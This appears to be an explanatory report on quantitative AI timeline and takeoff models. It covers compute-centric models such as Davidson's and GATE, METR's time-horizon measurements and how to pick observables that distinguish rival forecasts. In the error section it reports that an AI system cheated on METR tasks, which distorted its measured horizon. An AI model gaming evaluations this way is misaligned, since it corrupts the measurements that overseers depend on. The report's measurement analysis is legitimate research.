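# Extracting diagnostic observables from quantitative AI takeoff and timeline models

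## What the models calculate and what makes an observable diagnostic

Quantitative models of AI progress are sets of equations that turn assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation into dated forecasts. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach some milestone, and a takeoff model estimates how many months or years AI will then take to reach a much more powerful one. One model can do both. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, gave a median date of 2043 for AI that performs practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Its median takeoff was about three years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

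Forecasters measure takeoff from different starting points, which causes much confusion. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the Automated Coder, its milestone for AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) considers the milestone reached once such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the years before an Automated Coder may already count as takeoff in Davidson's sense. Two people can therefore call the same period a "slow takeoff" and a "long timeline", so anyone comparing their forecasts has to compare the milestones first.

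### The loop that the models share

Most of these models are built around the same feedback loop. Research labour and computing power ("compute") produce better algorithms, which get more AI capability from each unit of compute. The more capable AI then does more of the research, so research speeds up.

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute, relative to a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it in terms of how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability with better software. If training with 2025 algorithms takes a tenth as many FLOP (arithmetic operations) as training with 2020 algorithms to reach the same capability, software efficiency in 2025 is 10 on a 2020 base. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that trains with 100 times as many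 FLOP in 2025 as in 2020 therefore has 1,000 times the effective compute.

Effective compute can't be measured directly, because it depends on a judgment about when two AI systems are equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a statistical framework that puts many systems and many tests on one numerical scale. The AI Futures Project now displays a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in place of effective compute. In its mid-2026 update, the frontier stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. Another candidate measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a system compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a system to write code and solve science problems.

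The loop itself fits in two equations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cuts the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to 8:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is software efficiency, S′ its rate of gain, L human research labour and C compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute contribute. The automation share f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, which METR put between 0.25 and 0.5 for January 2026. L is divided by 1 − f because humans work only on the remaining tasks. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.

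The two remaining parameters affect the forecast most. The diminishing-returns exponent β measures how much harder further software gains become as software improves. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, a company needs 4 times the research input to keep efficiency growing at the same yearly rate if β is 0.3, 10 times if β is 0.5 and 100 times if β is 1. METR allows anything from 0.3 to 1. The automation velocity v sets how fast the automation share rises as effective compute grows. At v = 0.5, effective compute must grow 7.4-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Across METR's range for v, that factor runs from about 4.5 to 67.

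At METR's growth rates, fivefold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, effective compute rises 13-fold in a year. With 1/v in the middle of METR's range, this raises an automation share of 50% to about 71%. Humans then have 29% of the tasks to cover instead of 50%, which has the same effect as increasing the staff by a factor of 1.7. This raises research output by only about 12%, because α is about 0.2 at the middle of the note's ranges, while the extra compute nearly doubles it. In METR's full simulations, compute growth also contributes more to research output than labour growth does.

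METR offers the note only as a timeline model because it has no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from results. The AI Futures Project's model has such a term, which matters most after the Automated Coder, when coding is no longer a bottleneck and further acceleration must come largely from better-chosen experiments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the best researchers' taste is about 4 times the median researcher's. If AI goes far beyond that level, takeoff could be much faster than METR's two equations imply.

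### Three speedups and Amdahl's law

Someone who says that AI makes research "twice as fast" could mean any of three quantities. Coding speedup, which many sources call "coding uplift", is how many times faster engineers code with AI than without it. Labour speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, as if each worked that many times faster. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. Coding speedup is usually the largest of the three and progress speedup the smallest, and much confusion about the evidence comes from quoting one as if it were another.

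Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why the labour speedup is smaller than the coding speedup. If a fraction f of a job becomes instant, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. For example, if a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding and AI makes the coding instant, the other half, spent reading, planning and interpreting results, still takes five hours. The coding speedup is infinite, but the labour speedup is 2x. If 90% of the work became instant, the labour speedup would be 10x, and at 99% it would be 100x.

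The law in this strict form assumes that more code is useless without more of everything else. In METR's note, Kwa (2026) tests that assumption against a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half of research is not coding and the strict law holds, code output could at most have doubled. So unless most of the new code is padding, extra code must have some value even without more of the other work. Kwa's preferred formula multiplies the two kinds of work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. With coding at half of working time, an eightfold coding speedup gives a labour speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

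Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a labour speedup of 2.8x becomes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8x, and Kwa takes this as the speedup of AI research and development overall. (The exponent on labour is higher than in METR's note because the note treats automation as extra staff. Ten people get less done in an hour than one person working ten times as fast.)

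Even 1.8x is too high for the progress speedup if capabilities also grow through bigger training runs, because AI does little to speed up that growth. If software supplies half the growth in effective compute, it has to improve 3 times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from about this range, widens it to 2–3x and squares it, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. This gives a labour speedup of 4–9x for a doubling of overall progress, or perhaps 10x once the easier ideas are gone. Kwa's estimate for a doubling is only 3.5x. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates differ on what has to double, so a survey that found a labour speedup of 5x would have to be interpreted differently under each.

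### Four conditions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data. They recommend sensitivity analyses, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and triggers tied to observable indicators. Participants in a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), however, doubted that evidence can settle the dispute. Whether evidence can settle it depends partly on which quantities people watch.

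An observable is a model output that someone can measure in the world. Rival settings are two or more sets of parameter values for one model, each representing a view that someone holds. In the AI Futures Project's simplest model, for example, Kokotajlo's median estimates are a coding speedup of 2x in mid-2026, a doubling of the speedup's excess over 1 every 5 months, and an Automated Coder at 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. A rival who accepted all of these estimates except the pace, and thought the excess doubles every 10 months, would expect the Automated Coder to take 42 months.

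The two people's curves for the coding speedup differ by at most 0.25 up to mid-2026, but seven months later they reach 3.6x and 2.6x. If surveys can measure the speedup to within 1.0 (an invented figure), past data cannot distinguish the two curves, but data from the next year can. The separation date is the first date at which the gap between rival runs exceeds the observable's measurement error. In this example, it is seven months after mid-2026.

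Coding speedup would in that case be a diagnostic observable, meaning a quantity for which rival settings that fit the past equally well soon give values that differ by more than the measurement error. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measured value under one setting divided by its probability under the other, will then probably be far from 1. A quantity must meet four conditions at once to be diagnostic, and many interesting quantities fail one of them.

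To be diagnostic, an observable must be a quantity that the model outputs. Open Philanthropy's model can give a date for GDP growth of 30% a year or for AI that can readily automate 30% of research and development, but it has no variable for superhuman persuasion, so researchers who tested persuasion would have no model output to compare with their result.

A diagnostic observable must be measurable. The share of all cognitive tasks that AI can perform is central to Davidson's model, but Davidson concedes in the Open Philanthropy report that it is hard to measure, because the economy has no fixed list of tasks and the answer depends on how much AI is allowed to cost per task. The share for AI research alone is now better measured, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the company's research and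 development AI performs. Time horizon is more measurable than either share. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

An observable is diagnostic only if rival model runs agree on its past values, and software efficiency fails this test badly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the standard estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, with a new estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold. Over two years, the total fall is 9-fold under the first and up to 3,600-fold under the second. Some of the gap arises because the older figure covers pretraining in 2012–2023, while the newer one covers 2023–2025 and includes later stages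 of training. The measured gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a large one. Two people who start from such different histories can each read next year's figure as confirmation. Estimates of past research speedups are also unsettled. The AI Futures Project has lowered its own estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at the point where *AI 2027* begins.

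For an observable to be diagnostic, rival model runs must also predict near-term values that differ by more than the measurement error. Progress speedup may not meet this condition, even though Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of progress at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, as Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A measurement with that much spread could not distinguish a model setting that predicts 1.5x for next year from one that predicts 2.5x, although the difference is important.

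### The steps in order

1. Choose a model that outputs something measurable and covers the period in dispute. METR's two equations will do for a question about when AI research becomes 99% automated. A question about the years after the Automated Coder needs a model with research taste or something equivalent.
2. Set the rival parameter values, one set for each view that someone actually holds, and calibrate them until every set reproduces the same past. Without this step a later gap may be nothing more than an old disagreement carried forward.
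3. Run the rivals and record every observable at short intervals, monthly if possible. The arrival date of a milestone is the least useful output, since it comes too late to help.
4. Compare the gap between runs with the measurement error at each date, and rank the observables by separation date.
5. Look up the measurements that exist, and check which definition each of them uses. A published "uplift" may be a coding, labour or progress speedup.
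6. Repeat the exercise under other model structures. In METR's note AI approaches full automation of research and never reaches it, while in the AI Futures Project's model AI eventually automates all coding. An observable that separates the rivals under only one of these assumptions may be measuring the assumption.

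## Compute-centric models and the quantities they output

Compute-centric models treat AI capability as a function of effective compute and calculate automation, investment and economic growth from it. Anyone can run two of these models in a browser, the Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the paper *GATE* (2025) describes. Both project quantities such as training compute, spending and world output over time, so a user can compare a run with observed data long before AI reaches any milestone.

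### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI, meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess for the amount is 10^36 FLOP, with enormous uncertainty. Because the model splits training compute into hardware quality and spending, effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three factors:

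effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, needs 10,000 times less effective compute than AGI. The model's code derives the other thresholds from these two numbers by a fixed rule and interpolates between them.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute needed (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) |
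|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

The evidence for the 10,000-fold gap is thin and inconsistent. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparing human brains suggests a much smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might gain 120 points, and the matching rise in training compute is only 10- to 100-fold. The brain comparison deserves less weight because it measures ability on a single scale, while AI can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

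When AI takes over a share x of the work, people move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), as in Amdahl's law. Output can rise further because AI does more of the automated tasks than people did, up to a maximum multiple of 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). The parameter ρ is negative and sets how strongly the remaining human tasks limit output. At Davidson's best guess of −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses production functions of this type for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has capital, labour and effective compute as inputs, so a shortage of machines also limits output. In what he calls a wild guess, Davidson estimates that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold.

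Research has diminishing returns. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Steady progress therefore requires spending that grows exponentially.

In Davidson's model, investment follows its earlier trend until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up". From then on, labour for software research grows by 25% a year and inputs to hardware research grow by 17%. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and developers use a rapidly rising share of those chips for the largest training run until they reach a cap. Davidson acknowledges that these rates are rough assumptions and that the model does not explain why anyone invests.

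At every time step, the model calculates effective compute, looks up how many tasks AI can do, adds AI's work to research and production, and updates software, hardware and spending for the next step.

### Results with old and new inputs

By simple arithmetic, human investment alone would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives twelve. Automation cuts this to about five. Davidson's median of about three years comes from 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters. It is shorter partly because the median gap in those runs was only about 2,000-fold. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5. The online description gives a median date of 2045 instead of 2043 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. With a lower AGI requirement, centred on 10^31 FLOP, the medians fell to 2034 and 1.7 years.

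Davidson's report assumes that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which now looks slow. The standard estimate is now a threefold gain per year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. Davidson deliberately chose a conservative figure and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

A rough calculation shows how much newer data matter. *GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. After five years of software efficiency tripling annually, that is equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, the rate that METR's assumptions imply, it passes Davidson's 20% threshold in mid-2028 and the AGI threshold in early 2032. Takeoff would therefore take 3.6 years, even without acceleration from automation. The weak point is that software efficiency would have to rise nearly 80,000-fold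 in seven years.

### Which parameters matter

Epoch AI coded the model and tested its sensitivity by moving one parameter at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value, with the others fixed. Davidson ranks the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed as follows:

1. The training compute that AGI requires.
2. The compute gap between 20% and 100% of tasks.
3. The parallelisation penalty, meaning how much less than twice as fast research goes when the effort doubles.
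4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How far the remaining human tasks hold up research.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

The AGI requirement comes first partly because it limits the second parameter, the gap. If AGI needs only 1,000 times today's effective compute, the gap can't be 10,000-fold. A low requirement also means that developers can still move more of the world's chips into one training run, which is the quickest way to cross a small gap.

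Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis", which is fair because moving one parameter at a time hides interactions, and the ranking covers only effects on the length of takeoff. A parameter can strongly affect takeoff length but hardly affect next year's investment. The last column of the table below therefore follows from the model's equations, except in the row on automated tasks, where the published ranking applies directly.

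| Output | Values in the model | Who measures it now | Parameter that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of the largest run | Grows 5-fold a year after wake-up, later 2.5-fold, without automation | Epoch AI estimates physical training compute, model by model | Share of the world's chips that one run can use |
| AI investment | Software research inputs grow 25% a year after wake-up, hardware research inputs 17% | Companies, in their accounts | Growth rate of spending after wake-up |
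| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.4 years five years before full automation, and every 1.2 years two years before | Epoch AI and others, with estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Returns to software research |
| Share of tasks AI could automate | Rises from 20% to 100% in 2.9 years | No established measure for the economy; Anthropic for its own research | AGI training requirement, then the compute gap |
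| World output | Doubles every 8.4 years five years before full automation, and every 2.4 years two years before | World Bank | Compute gap |

These published values are poor checks until someone recalibrates the model. Software efficiency, which triples every year, is already growing faster than it does in the median run two years before full automation. World output grows at about 3% a year and so takes more than twenty years to double, as it does in the median run ten years before full automation. Full automation could therefore look imminent or remote, depending on which of the two a reader checked. Output is more misleading, because the model has no lag between developing an AI system and using it, and Davidson expects actual growth to come later than the model implies.

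### A counterintuitive result

Suppose a user raises Davidson's compute requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32. The gap parameter then has to rise from 10,000 to 10 million. This moves the investor wake-up about two and a half years earlier, although one would expect the timing of early automation to stay the same.

This happens because the rule that sets the thresholds stretches the whole curve when the gap widens, below 20% as well as above, so the compute needed for 6% automation falls about tenfold. Critics object that new information about the hardest tasks should not make the easiest ones easier. They have shown that a small code change that ties the lower thresholds to the 20% threshold alone removes the effect and lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 to 11 years. The model's author replies that if tasks cluster above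 20%, they probably cluster below it too. That is a reasonable default without other information, but a user with a specific reason to think that only the last tasks are hard would do better to change the code.

A second dispute concerns one of Davidson's headline conclusions, that for a given AGI requirement a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. In the model, a wider gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed for AGI slows takeoff, but it also lets AI start helping with research sooner. The objection is that whatever makes takeoff slow in the real world may change other parameters too. Obstacles to automation could widen the gap and also make the remaining human tasks worse bottlenecks. With a 10-million-fold gap, ρ at −1.25 and no option to substitute longer thinking for training, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI. The objection is right,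 and it applies to any comparison of rival settings, because a view about AI usually implies values for several parameters and changing only one of them doesn't represent a view anyone holds.

### What GATE adds

GATE keeps the idea of compute thresholds but replaces Davidson's fixed investment rates with the choices of a hypothetical planner. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner maximizes the value households get from consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year, and by default knows in advance how automation will unfold. The cost of adding chips rises roughly with the fourth power of the rate of expansion, and 30% of the chip stock wears out every year.

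Software improves according to this equation:

S′/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ(S)

S is software efficiency and I is yearly spending on software research. θ is set so that the equation matches current progress. φ is the diminishing-returns exponent, called β in METR's note, and λ makes additional spending less effective than the spending before it. The last factor, Λ, falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches a ceiling, which GATE's table of defaults sets at 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025. The 80,000-fold gain calculated above would exceed that ceiling.

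Far below the ceiling, each doubling of spending in GATE eventually produces λ/φ doublings of software efficiency. With λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32, that is 0.44 doublings, about a third of the 1.25 in Davidson's model. Both figures rest on similar evidence about returns to research, but GATE's is lower because Epoch AI multiplies λ by 0.35 to reflect that doubling a research budget does not double the research labour it buys.

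In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can automate starts at 10% and rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, by default between about 10^30.6 and 10^36.5 FLOP. AI can also use up to 100,000 times as much compute when it runs, which counts as a 316-fold larger training run, so a run of about 10^34 FLOP is enough for full automation. GATE's base year is 2025 and Davidson's is 2020, so compute requirements have to be converted before they are copied from one model to the other. If software improved threefold a year in between, GATE's 10^36.5 corresponds to almost 10^39 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, nearly 800 times Davidson's requirement.

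AI and human work then combine with capital to produce world output:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, A is a constant and W is total work across all tasks. Tasks are complements in W (ρ = −0.65), so the scarcest kinds of work limit the total.

### GATE's results and its reviewers

GATE's headline result is a range rather than a median date. In the results Epoch AI announced for *GATE* (2025), the world reaches enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year.

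The default run's first-year investment is far above actual spending. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025 and world growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. Potlogea and Ho tried three additions that should slow investment and growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot change tasks. The first barely changed investment in 2025. The first two together lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still enormous.

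The GATE paper takes this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A simpler explanation is that real investors lack the planner's foresight and its access to all of world output. Either way, GATE's investment path can't serve as a diagnostic observable at the default settings, because it does not reproduce the past. The relation between automation and growth is more useful. In the default run, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% only at about 50–70%. With all three additions, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40%. Someone who believes that AI already does a third of the world's work has to explain why growth is far below these figures.

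GATE omits AI-driven progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth, and shortages of training data, which would lower it. In the model, software can do physical tasks without robots, and new kinds of work never appear. It also has no competing companies, wages or prices.

Ryan Greenblatt's objections are more serious for modeling takeoff. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt credits GATE with a better account of how AI revenue pays for more chip factories, but considers some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. GATE also has no separate term for the compute used in research experiments, although Greenblatt thinks companies spend more on those than on training. The most aggressive preset on the website gave a much slower takeoff than Greenblatt's median, and changing parameters did not seem to close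 the gap.

Potlogea and Ho concede much of this. In GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year, so they say the model rules out a software intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving its own software without much more compute). The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE favourably, valuing it as a framework that links AI to investment across the whole economy. The two reviews are compatible because GATE is a reasonable model of investment and growth, but it cannot represent both sides of a disagreement about a software intelligence explosion.

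| Output | Values in GATE at the default settings | Who measures it now | Parameter that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025; about 10^34 for full automation | Epoch AI, model by model | Compute required for full automation |
| AI investment | $25 trillion in 2025 | Companies, in their accounts | Investors' uncertainty about automation |
| Software efficiency | Initial growth rate of 70% a year, slowing towards the ceiling | Epoch AI and others | Returns to research, later the ceiling |
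| Share of tasks automated | 10% at the start | No established measure for the economy | Compute gap |
| World output | Grows 23% in 2027 | World Bank | Compute gap, through the share of tasks automated |

Epoch AI has not published a ranking of GATE's parameters like the one for Davidson's model, but the GATE paper names the compute gap as the main control on the speed of automation. The other entries in the last column follow from GATE's equations and from Potlogea and Ho's experiments.

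GATE also needs more care to run. It has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the search it uses to find the planner's choices sometimes fails. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists. The paper names ρ, the compute gap and the planner's risk aversion as parameters that cause trouble outside their recommended ranges.

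### When to choose a compute-centric model

These models suit disputes about compute, investment and the wider economy. If one person expects chip supply to hold AI back and another expects spending to overcome any shortage, the Full Takeoff Model can represent both views and project training compute under each. It is also better than GATE for disputes about what happens if investors lose interest, because the user sets spending growth directly. GATE is better for studying the effects of a chip tax, a cap on training runs or a research subsidy, because investment in GATE responds to such policies.

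Both models are awkward to use for a dispute about the next twelve months of research inside one company. GATE runs in one-year steps, so it cannot distinguish between rival positions within months, and neither model has coding speedup among its main outputs. Kwa's eight-parameter model is easier to calibrate for this purpose, but it takes compute growth as given instead of deriving it from a model of the economy.

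Of the outputs in the two tables, AI investment and physical training compute are the best to watch first. Their measurement is less disputed than that of software efficiency, and both should respond well before world output does. But investment reflects what investors expect AI to do, so it could boom whether or not they are right to expect rapid automation. A user who sees spending rise faster than either rival predicted should therefore update the investment parameters but keep the compute gap unchanged until there is evidence about which tasks AI can do.

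## Models that extrapolate benchmarks, coding speedups or revenue

The most influential parameter in Davidson's model is the compute that AGI requires, which nobody can observe before AGI exists. Another group of models starts from quantities that can already be measured, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up engineers, or how much money it earns. A forecaster measures how fast one of these is growing, decides what value it will have once AI can replace a company's programmers, and calculates when the trend will reach that threshold. The threshold is usually the hardest part to justify. In 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its preferred quantity largely because nobody could say what the threshold was for the old one.

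### How METR measures a time horizon

The old quantity was time horizon, which uses task length as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether AI will succeed at it, so the measure is sensible. Agents tend to have more trouble stringing many actions together than completing any single step.

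METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. After reviewers have checked the runs for cheating, METR fits a curve that has this form:

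P = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is how long the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.6 (an invented slope), the agent succeeds on 65% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3.2 hours.

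A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon is also a poor guide to how the agent will do on any particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers or new hires, and an engineer who already knows the code might need much less time.

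The choice of tasks affects the result at least as much. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. By those estimates, the same AI's horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second.

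*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap on company work. At 80% success, Naam's METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers these horizons from each system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But even Redwood's smaller gap shows that a one-week horizon on METR's suite doesn't mean AI can do a week of an engineer's job.

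### The trend depends on where it starts

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows the doubling times under both versions. Its last column extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes under version 1.1 to a working month of 167 hours.

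| Systems included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 | Time from 320 minutes to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 32 months |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 months |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 months |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast more than the new tasks do, so quoted doubling times of seven months and three months may well come from the same chart. The near-identical figures in the top row are not independent, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems. From 2023, the new tasks do make the line steeper, because they lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

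Newer evidence favours the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also started rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The acceleration is therefore less likely to be an artefact of METR's tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

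METR's latest update, in November 2026, supports this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

### How wide the error is

The measurements for individual systems are far less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy." For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. At the current pace, horizons take almost ten months to grow from 8.5 hours to 55, so a single such measurement can't show whether a system is on trend or several months ahead of it.

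The intervals are wide because version 1.1 has too few hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

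Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than the shortage of tasks does. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress.

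*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the fast growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes. Growth has not slowed since horizons passed half an hour, however, which makes this less worrying.

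*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, which gives the suite headroom again by adding tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI researchers need this kind of skill, and a time horizon on checkable tasks does not measure it.

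### From the *AI 2027* model to the AI Futures Model

The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. One version extended METR's trend to the horizon such a coder would need. Another estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real engineering work. Both accounted crudely for AI's help with research.

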